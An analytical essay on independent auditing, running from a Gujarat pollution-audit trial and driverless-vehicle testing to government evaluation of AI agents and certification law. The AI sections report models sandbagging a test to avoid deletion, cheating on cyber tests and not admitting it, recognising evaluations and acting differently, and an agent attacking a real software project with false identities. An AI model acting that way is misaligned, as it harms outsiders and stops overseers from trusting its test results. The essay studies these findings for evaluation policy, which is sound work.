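In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator in Gujarat, India, to test these ideas on pollution audits. The state's High Court had required outside audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year to measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

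The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.
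- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

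| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, although auditors still placed too many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

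The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the trial's funders, records a fall in one measure of organic pollution in waste water from about 300 milligrams per litre to about 150. Most of the overall effect came from water. The fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

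The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution and many remained over the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was under half the limit.

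The team also had retired officials make extra government inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants. These plants received more warnings and about 3.1 inspections a year, compared with 1.4 at the rest, but their pollution did not fall significantly. That result was preliminary, and the estimated fall was about half the size of the audit effect, so the inspections may have helped a little.

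The trial cannot show which of its four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The trial also lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The extra auditing and back-checks cost about $580 per plant per year. The researchers tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,300 per plant, but their estimates were too rough to be sure that the benefit exceeded the cost.

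Gujarat later required auditors to be assigned at random and their work to be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the research network that Duflo directs. India's national rules of 2025 go less far. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules forbid auditors to have financial ties with the plants they audit, but still let plants hire auditors and leave payment to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes random allocation as only a possibility.

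### Judgements that are hard to re-check

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could go to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare its reading with a legal limit. Some of the evidence about the shuttle can be checked in a similar way. A second laboratory could measure its stopping distance again, or repeat the test in which a script always proposes driving on and only the monitor can prevent a collision. The regulator would need to keep a copy of the software version that the assessor tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Without that copy, a different result might reflect an update instead of a false report.

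Other parts of the assessment depend on judgement, so a back-checker cannot simply repeat a measurement. An assessor has to judge whether the maker's list of hazards is complete, and whether 1 in 100 is a fair figure for the chance that the monitor is imperfect. Two honest experts may disagree, and a year without a crash would not show which of them was right. Suppose a back-check exposes only a quarter of false passes because the rest look like differences of opinion. In the invented example, re-checking one case in five then raises the chance of detection from 5 per cent to only 9.75 per cent. The expected penalty is $97,500, so a false pass worth $100,000 is profitable again. An accuracy bonus might do harm here, since it would reward assessors for agreeing with the back-checker even when both were wrong.

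Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor with the same access repeat an audit, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose an assessor who is careless or unusually lenient, but not a mistake that the whole profession makes. Duflo and colleagues mention the economist Rahman's idea that an employer could secretly add $20 to a till to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. Similarly, a regulator could, with the maker's help, remove a known hazard from a copy of the safety case and see whether the assessor notices. That would test diligence directly, but only on hazards that somebody has already thought of.

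The back-checkers in Gujarat also took their own samples. A second assessor who reads the same driving logs as the first learns nothing new if the maker could have altered them. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade the evidence separately from the auditor's independence, and also grade how far the auditor and the audited system share components such as an AI model. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by an assessor paid independently of the maker would still get a low grade if it relied on records that the maker can edit.

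Removing the reward for a false pass matters more where back-checks are weak, and random assignment removes it whether or not anyone can repeat the assessment. Random assignment is harder to arrange for autonomous systems, however. In the first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms that could do much the same job, whereas a shuttle's assessor must understand its particular kind of planner. Koopman's definition of independence requires competence as well as having no stake in the result. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. They also think that large institutions with reputations to protect may misreport less than Gujarat's small private firms did, which would favour the big testing companies. But they add that American experience shows that reputation alone does not keep reporting reliable, even in markets with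 only a few large firms.

Changing who pays may be easier than assigning assessors at random. Brundage and colleagues list business customers, insurers, regulator-run funds and industry levies as possible sources of funding. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate assessments, but only of the losses they cover. The paper does not recommend any of these models because there is little evidence on how well they work.

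## What outside testers have found in vehicles and AI agents

An outside assessor can drive the vehicle or run the AI model and see what it does, instead of relying on records that the maker could have edited. Researchers at the University of Michigan have done this with driving software, and the UK government's AI Security Institute does it with AI models. Both groups have found dangerous behaviour, but they have also run into limits on what a test can establish.

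### How many miles a clean record needs

The simplest test of a driverless vehicle is to let it drive and count the deaths. But deaths are so rare that a clean record proves little until it is extremely long. If a vehicle kills people at an average rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives r × n ≈ 3. So after n miles without a death:

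95% upper bound on the death rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. To show that a vehicle has a rate below one per 100 million, its maker needs about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 82 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two to about 630 million. The same reasoning produced the 4,600 failure-free demands at Sizewell B, where the engineers wanted 99 per cent confidence and so used 4.6 in place of the 3.

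A new route or a software update can invalidate the count, just as it can invalidate the planner's failure rate, so a maker that updates its planner every month might never finish counting. By the time a fleet has driven 300 million miles on public roads, the public has already been exposed to the risk the test was supposed to measure.

Mileage is better evidence about events that happen often. Drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so a million miles without a crash would show that a vehicle crashes less often than they do. A large robotaxi fleet can cover that distance within weeks. But a low rate of ordinary crashes does not rule out a rare fatal flaw, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road.

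### A driving test and an accelerated simulation

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third-party programme that would not need hundreds of millions of miles of driving. It consists of two black-box tests, which require no information about how the vehicle works inside.

The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, is similar to a human driving test. The team chose 14 skills for its trial, such as following another car, turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian. The team cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, which is a reason to test ordinary driving before rare events.

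The test cases come from recordings of real traffic. For the skill of reacting to a car that cuts in, the team collected 11,701 cut-ins and recorded the gap and the difference in speed. It then graded possible cases by how hard the vehicle would have to brake. A high-risk case requires braking as hard as the hardest 1 per cent in the recordings, and the test leaves out cases that require harder braking than any recorded driver achieved. Because the software may respond differently to the same situation, the testers run each case three times, and a vehicle that collides in any run fails the skill.

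The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, sends the vehicle on whole trips through simulated traffic. The simulated drivers behave like recorded ones but make dangerous moves far more often. The tester then corrects the result for the added danger, a technique called importance sampling.

Suppose drivers cut in dangerously close to the shuttle in 1 encounter out of 10,000, and the shuttle hits 1 in 10 of them. In ordinary traffic it would crash once in 100,000 encounters. If the simulated drivers cut in this way in 1 encounter out of 10, the shuttle crashes once in 100. Because the simulation makes these cut-ins a thousand times as common, the tester counts each crash as a thousandth of a crash. This gives the same estimate, one crash in 100,000 encounters, with about a thousandth of the driving.

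The correction works only if the tester knows how common the danger is. If drivers actually cut in dangerously in 1 encounter out of 5,000, the shuttle will crash twice as often as estimated. If the simulated drivers never do something that real drivers do, no correction can account for it.

As a check, the team ran the simulation without the exaggeration and compared it with Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 times for real drivers. The mix of crash types also closely matched Ann Arbor's records. This is good evidence that the simulation captures how human drivers collide with one another. But people may behave differently around a driverless vehicle, and records of human crashes don't show whether they do.

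### Autoware's results

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of a widely used open-source driving program. The tests covered city streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills.

| Skill | Test cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
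|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle that merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
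| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |
| The six skills it passed | 36 to 84 each | 0% |

The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. A collision shows that the software can fail, but passing 36 out of 36 cases is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 8 per cent on similar cases. Autoware was also overcautious in several of the skills it passed. It reacted too strongly to most of the cars that cut in, and waited several seconds after a pedestrian left the crosswalk.

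In the simulated traffic, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with traffic lights and roundabouts. The team estimated its crash rate at 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. Human drivers crash at a rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or once every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about a thousand times as often. The true ratio is probably somewhat smaller, because human drivers don't report every minor bump and the simulation counted impacts below 5 miles per hour, but under-reporting could hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

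The result doesn't measure the safety of commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because it is available to researchers, and they acknowledge that it may not perform as well as systems like Waymo's. They also bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. Perception errors therefore caused none of these crashes, and the test did not cover failures like the shuttle's failure to detect a pedestrian in a pale coat.

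The simulation also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, Autoware recalculated its path when another car edged in, and got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. The team reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware took its right of way even when other drivers were clearly not going to stop. In a third, it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its software for predicting other cars' movements ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this as a known limitation.

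Black-box testing can give the same score to a vehicle whose monitor overrides a bad planner every few miles and one whose planner rarely errs. To tell them apart, the assessor would have to inspect their internals or test the monitors alone.

### Ten test cases on a Tesla

Liu and colleagues also took two real cars to Mcity, the university's test track. One was a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. They tested two skills, responding to a vehicle turning left across the car's path and to a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla drove at about 20 miles per hour and passed all ten cases, five for each skill.

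This is very little evidence. Five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent, using the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the 3 ÷ n rule is accurate only for large n. The team did not test the other 12 skills on the Tesla or estimate its crash rate. Tesla has since replaced version 12.5.5, so the result does not apply to the software its cars run now. Autoware failed both skills in simulation, but those results cannot be fairly compared with a handful of Tesla runs on a track at 20 miles per hour.

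The researchers present the Tesla trial only as a demonstration that an outsider can run such a test. They attached only a precise GPS unit to the car, sent the car no information and used no data connection from Tesla. A maker cannot easily prevent this kind of test once it has sold the car.

The second car was a Lincoln running Autoware on the real track among virtual vehicles. As in simulation, it crashed in various ways, including a collision with a virtual car that ran a red light. The team again fed it object positions directly. The university runs the track, so it would benefit if outside testing became routine, but it has published the scores for each skill.

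### Who tests AI agents, and with what access

Anyone can buy a Tesla to test, but testers can only examine an unreleased AI model if the company gives them access. They usually need more access than an ordinary customer gets.

The most active government tester is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had evaluated more than 30 models between its founding in November 2023 and the end of 2025, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the subjects of AISI's tests as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. AISI also tests whether a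 model misbehaves without being asked to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether an agent working as an assistant in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research.

A capability test measures what the model could do for a determined attacker, so the tester wants the developer's safety filters off, whereas a propensity test measures what the model tends to do by itself, so the tester wants conditions that resemble ordinary use. AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with the large laboratories, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, which AISI published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the full written reasoning of every model they studied, including models from Anthropic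 and OpenAI, and ran the models with their cyber filters off. They had no information about how the companies had trained the models, so they could only offer hypotheses about why the models behaved as they did.

Private evaluators also take part. AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so its findings on that skill probably erred on the side of caution. But a company could just as easily give testers a weaker version.

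Some evaluators may soon work inside the companies. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes tasks these evaluators could do, such as checking whether a company's monitors catch deception and reading samples of the activity that the monitors flagged. For now, developers still do much of the safety testing internally, as Business Standard reported in November in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

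### Models that suspect a test

A car drives the same way on a test track as on any other road, but an AI model may notice that its surroundings look artificial and act differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by counting how often the model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

In one of its alignment tests, AISI found this in 96 per cent of cases for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026). The figure for the older Mythos 5 was only 2 per cent in the October investigation. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test had been for, it recognised a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time.

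Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each one attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of such an attack in 60 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, in none. The later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from models noticing the test and behaving well because of it. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

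Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 100 runs, but its reasoning mentions a possible test in 96 of them. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3 per cent if the tester counts all 100 runs, and 53 per cent if the tester counts only the four with no mention of a test. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, since a model may mention a test without changing its behaviour, but nobody knows where between the two the true rate lies. In the Michigan simulation, the tester could correct for the exaggerated danger because the size of the exaggeration was known, but there is no comparable factor for a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

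The direction of the error is also uncertain, because a model may behave better than it would in real use if it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse if it believes its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. It attacked outsiders in 32 per cent of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that it might have acted differently on the real internet. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had once attacked real people while stating that they were simulated.

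Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen, compared six models' results on a test of whether agents respect warnings with the same models' behaviour in similar situations from real use. The models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test therefore made the models look worse than they were in real use, which is less expected than the reverse. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones.

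The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. When it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded 23 per cent of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately. As OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank models even though its scores were wrong.

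An outside tester could not have made this comparison alone, because it requires records of real use that only the developer holds. The main argument for self-certification is the developer's knowledge of its own system, and here that knowledge was needed to find out how misleading the test could be.

Testers also cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may notice a test without writing that down. Anthropic has also looked for signs of awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the model's audit records, reviewers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour,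 or in which direction. Models' written reasoning may also become a poorer guide. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, from AISI's tests before release, that many of the properties that let people oversee a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Assessors need to observe a model's conduct because interviews alone can miss harmful behavior. In the October investigation, the researchers replayed the moment before an attack and added evidence that the target was a real person. They then either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would do harm. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in the same circumstances in which, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people.

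Capability tests can also be wrong because a model can underperform on purpose. In 2025 work by OpenAI and the private evaluator Apollo Research, the o3 model took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, o3 worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

A model can also score too high by breaking the rules of the exercise. AISI found in July that every model it had tested cheated in some of its cyber tests. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the automated monitor may have missed some of it.

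Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In results AISI published in December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The tested models lacked the protections of the public versions, and AISI says the results show only a minimum of what they can do. Once a model passes a test every time, the test can no longer measure how much stronger the next model is. OpenAI also reports that a test environment that convinces one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

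### The test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI had set them a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which it ran 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure their full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes actions against outsiders in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs and was responsible for nine of the 10.

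In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because AISI had allowed internet access. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The team then stopped every run within an hour. Unlike the shuttle, the exercise had no monitor that could block an action as it happened. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

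The exercise itself also contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. In others, agents exceeded their limits even though they had the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought safety-trained models would not need this instruction.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and that it could resume most of its testing.

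In this incident, AISI was investigating its own test, much as a developer investigates its own system. It worked with Anthropic, and each published its own analysis. Both had a reputation at stake, Anthropic for its model and AISI for its test. AISI is also giving the records to METR for an independent review. METR did not design the test or build the model, but it is not fully independent because it relies on Anthropic for access to its models in other work.

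Anthropic's replays support AISI's main finding. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

Preventing tests from reaching real people can make them easier for models to recognise. Internet access makes an exercise more realistic, but it also lets an agent reach outsiders. For the October investigation, AISI simulated everything the agents would see, with no connection to the internet, so that nothing they did could hurt anyone. GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left the model out of their main comparison of what models say and what they do.

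## How laws divide certification between makers and outsiders

AISI can test an unreleased model only if its maker agrees. A law can take that choice away from the maker, but laws differ in how far they go. Some let makers declare their own products fit for sale, and the government intervenes only when something goes wrong. Others require an official to decide first, using evidence that an outside body has examined. The hospital shuttle could therefore need government approval in one country but only its maker's signature in another.

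| Regime | Who decides before use | Main evidence | Outside check after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, federal law | The maker | The maker's tests against equipment standards | Crash reports, investigations, recalls |
| EU automated vehicles | A national approval authority | The maker's safety case, plus an outside body's audit and tests | Reports from the maker, spot checks, withdrawal of approval |
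| Great Britain, 2024 Act (not yet fully in force) | The transport secretary | Proof that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Monitoring, suspension, incident inspectors |
| EU drones of medium risk | A national aviation authority | A declaration, supporting evidence or third-party validation, depending on risk | Withdrawal of authorisation |
| EU, AI that screens job applicants (from December 2027) | The maker | The maker's own documentation | National market surveillance |
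| EU, the most capable AI models | The maker | The maker's own evaluations | Commission evaluations, restrictions and fines |

### American cars

In the United States, car makers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA does not approve designs before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lamps, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that they are mostly written for vehicles with a human driver. The shuttle's maker would have to certify its stopping distance, but no standard covers whether the planner detects pedestrians.

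NHTSA can catch faults that self-certification missed, but usually only after they have appeared on the road. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Before that, the agency often learned of such crashes from the news. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance between June and December 2025. The agency's follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026.

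NHTSA does review a vehicle in advance if the vehicle does not meet a standard, for example because it has no brake pedal. The maker must apply for an exemption, and the agency invites public comment before it decides. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Since June 2025 the agency has also attached an "operational authorization" to exemptions for automated vehicles. This limits the vehicles to their current capabilities, and the agency can widen or tighten it later. Amazon's Zoox obtained an exemption in the summer of 2026, while Tesla put its Cybercab on the road without one and now faces an investigation, according to Techdirt.

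This review is the closest thing to a licence in federal car law, but fewer vehicles may need it in future. NHTSA has proposed dropping requirements for gear displays, windscreen wipers and brake pedals in vehicles that have no manual controls. The vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. A shuttle without a brake pedal would no longer break the standard, so its maker could sell it without the agency reviewing it first.

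On 26 June 2026 NHTSA also withdrew its main plan for independent assessors, AV STEP, a voluntary programme for which it had drafted conflict-of-interest rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the main reason was that few companies would have joined, as the car industry had warned. Commenters had also raised concerns about the independent assessors, which NHTSA had called an essential element. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory. Makers evidently did not expect the benefits of voluntary outside assessment to outweigh its burdens.

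### A safety case or a driving test

The U.S. Congress and NHTSA have each been working on a way to bring driving behaviour into federal law. The main bill in Congress, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), would require a maker to develop a safety case before selling an automated vehicle. The safety case would have to support the maker's conclusion that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It would describe the hardware, software, operational design domain and hazard analysis, and explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. These include detecting pedestrians and cyclists, recognising the limits of its domain and stopping safely when it cannot continue.

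Under the bill, the maker would judge its own case and give it to the government only on request. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents American truckers, objected that officials would not have to verify a case and might never see one, as Land Line's *Been there, done that, didn't work* reports. The association's members could lose work to driverless trucks, but its description of the bill is correct. The transport secretary could set "objective content requirements", which would let officials check whether a section was missing, but they would still have no duty to judge whether the argument was good.

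The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of a vehicle once its maker had a safety case. States would keep control of traffic law, registration and insurance, and injured people could still sue. A House subcommittee passed the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Debbie Dingell withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted no, although she expected an eventual agreement, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch found no further progress by late November.

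A separate bill on driverless trucks and buses, the BUILD America 250 Act, would have the Department of Transportation write a standard within two years. Makers would use a safety case to show that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that makers would certify themselves against this standard too. Despite its title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a House committee's 62 to 2 vote in May to approve the bill. The full House never voted on it, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* Bills that have not passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

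NHTSA is working on something more like a driving test. On 10 March 2026 it began a rulemaking on the performance of automated driving systems. According to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, the agency expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and objective, repeatable tests for them, much as the Michigan researchers did with their 14 skills. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to finish before the presidential term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agenda scheduled only a request for comments, for October. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a review from mid-November, lists new proposals on lighting and tyres but not that request, so the request may be late.

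NHTSA prefers tests partly because federal law requires its standards to be objective, so that makers can tell for themselves whether their vehicles comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) reminded the agency of this requirement. But tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to include, and a planner could be trained to pass them. A safety case can cover rarer hazards and the design of the monitor, but someone has to review it critically. H.R. 7390 would require a safety case but would not provide for that review.

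### Three groups of American states

Federal law governs the vehicle, and the states decide who may operate it on their roads. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten jurisdictions and sorts most of them into three groups, based on the rules as of January 2026.

| Group | Members | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
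| Baseline compliance | Georgia, North Carolina | Registration, insurance, and the maker's own certification that the vehicle meets federal standards and traffic law |
| Administrative self-certification | Arizona, Washington | All of that, plus a plan for dealing with the police, a self-certification filed through an official channel, and crash reports |
| Permit | California, Pennsylvania, Texas, District of Columbia | All of that, plus a permit or authorisation before operating |

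Michigan and Wyoming are exceptions. Michigan has no permit system but requires a maker to obtain recognition from the state and prove that it has insurance before testing. Wyoming only encourages operators to notify the authorities before they arrive.

Pennsylvania's place in the table is also doubtful. Ahsan and colleagues list it among the permit states, but in their detailed comparison they describe its model as "self-certification with elaborate guidelines" and add that the state can withdraw approval if a company operates outside the conditions of its self-certification. Both descriptions may be right. The company certifies its own vehicles, and the state's transport department relies on that to issue an approval, which lasts until something important changes. Anyone who counts permit states as examples of outside assessment should probably leave Pennsylvania out.

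Even a real permit may involve little technical scrutiny. Texas has required authorisation for driverless vehicles only since September 2025. It requires safety documentation, insurance and a recording device, among other things, but does not define where or in what weather the vehicle may drive. California requires much more. A company that wants to carry passengers needs permits from two agencies, must first test on the state's roads for 30 days, and may operate only within the domain for which it has a permit. In both states the company supplies the evidence and a public agency reads it. These agencies are independent of the company, but Ahsan and colleagues do not compare how well each one can judge a safety argument. That ability matters at least as much as whether the state's authorisation is called a permit.

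The District of Columbia still requires a human safety driver. A bill to allow driverless taxis failed in November 2026 when a council committee split 3–3. The bill would have capped each company at 200 vehicles, according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

### Approval before sale in Europe and Britain

The European Union requires type approval. Its rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, initially covered only small production runs. The maker describes the driving system, its operational design domain and the company's safety management, and argues that the system is safe. A technical service appointed by the national authority audits these documents, tests the vehicle on a track and on the road, and checks whether the maker's simulations are credible. The national authority then decides whether to grant approval, which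 is valid throughout the EU.

This means someone outside the company reviews the safety case before anyone buys the vehicle. But the maker pays the fees and can usually choose which country to apply in and which technical service to hire, which is grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The EU changed its rules after Volkswagen sold type-approved diesel cars whose software cut emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. The European Commission can now test vehicles itself and fine a maker up to €30,000 for each one that does not comply. These checks serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat, but the maker can still usually choose the assessor.

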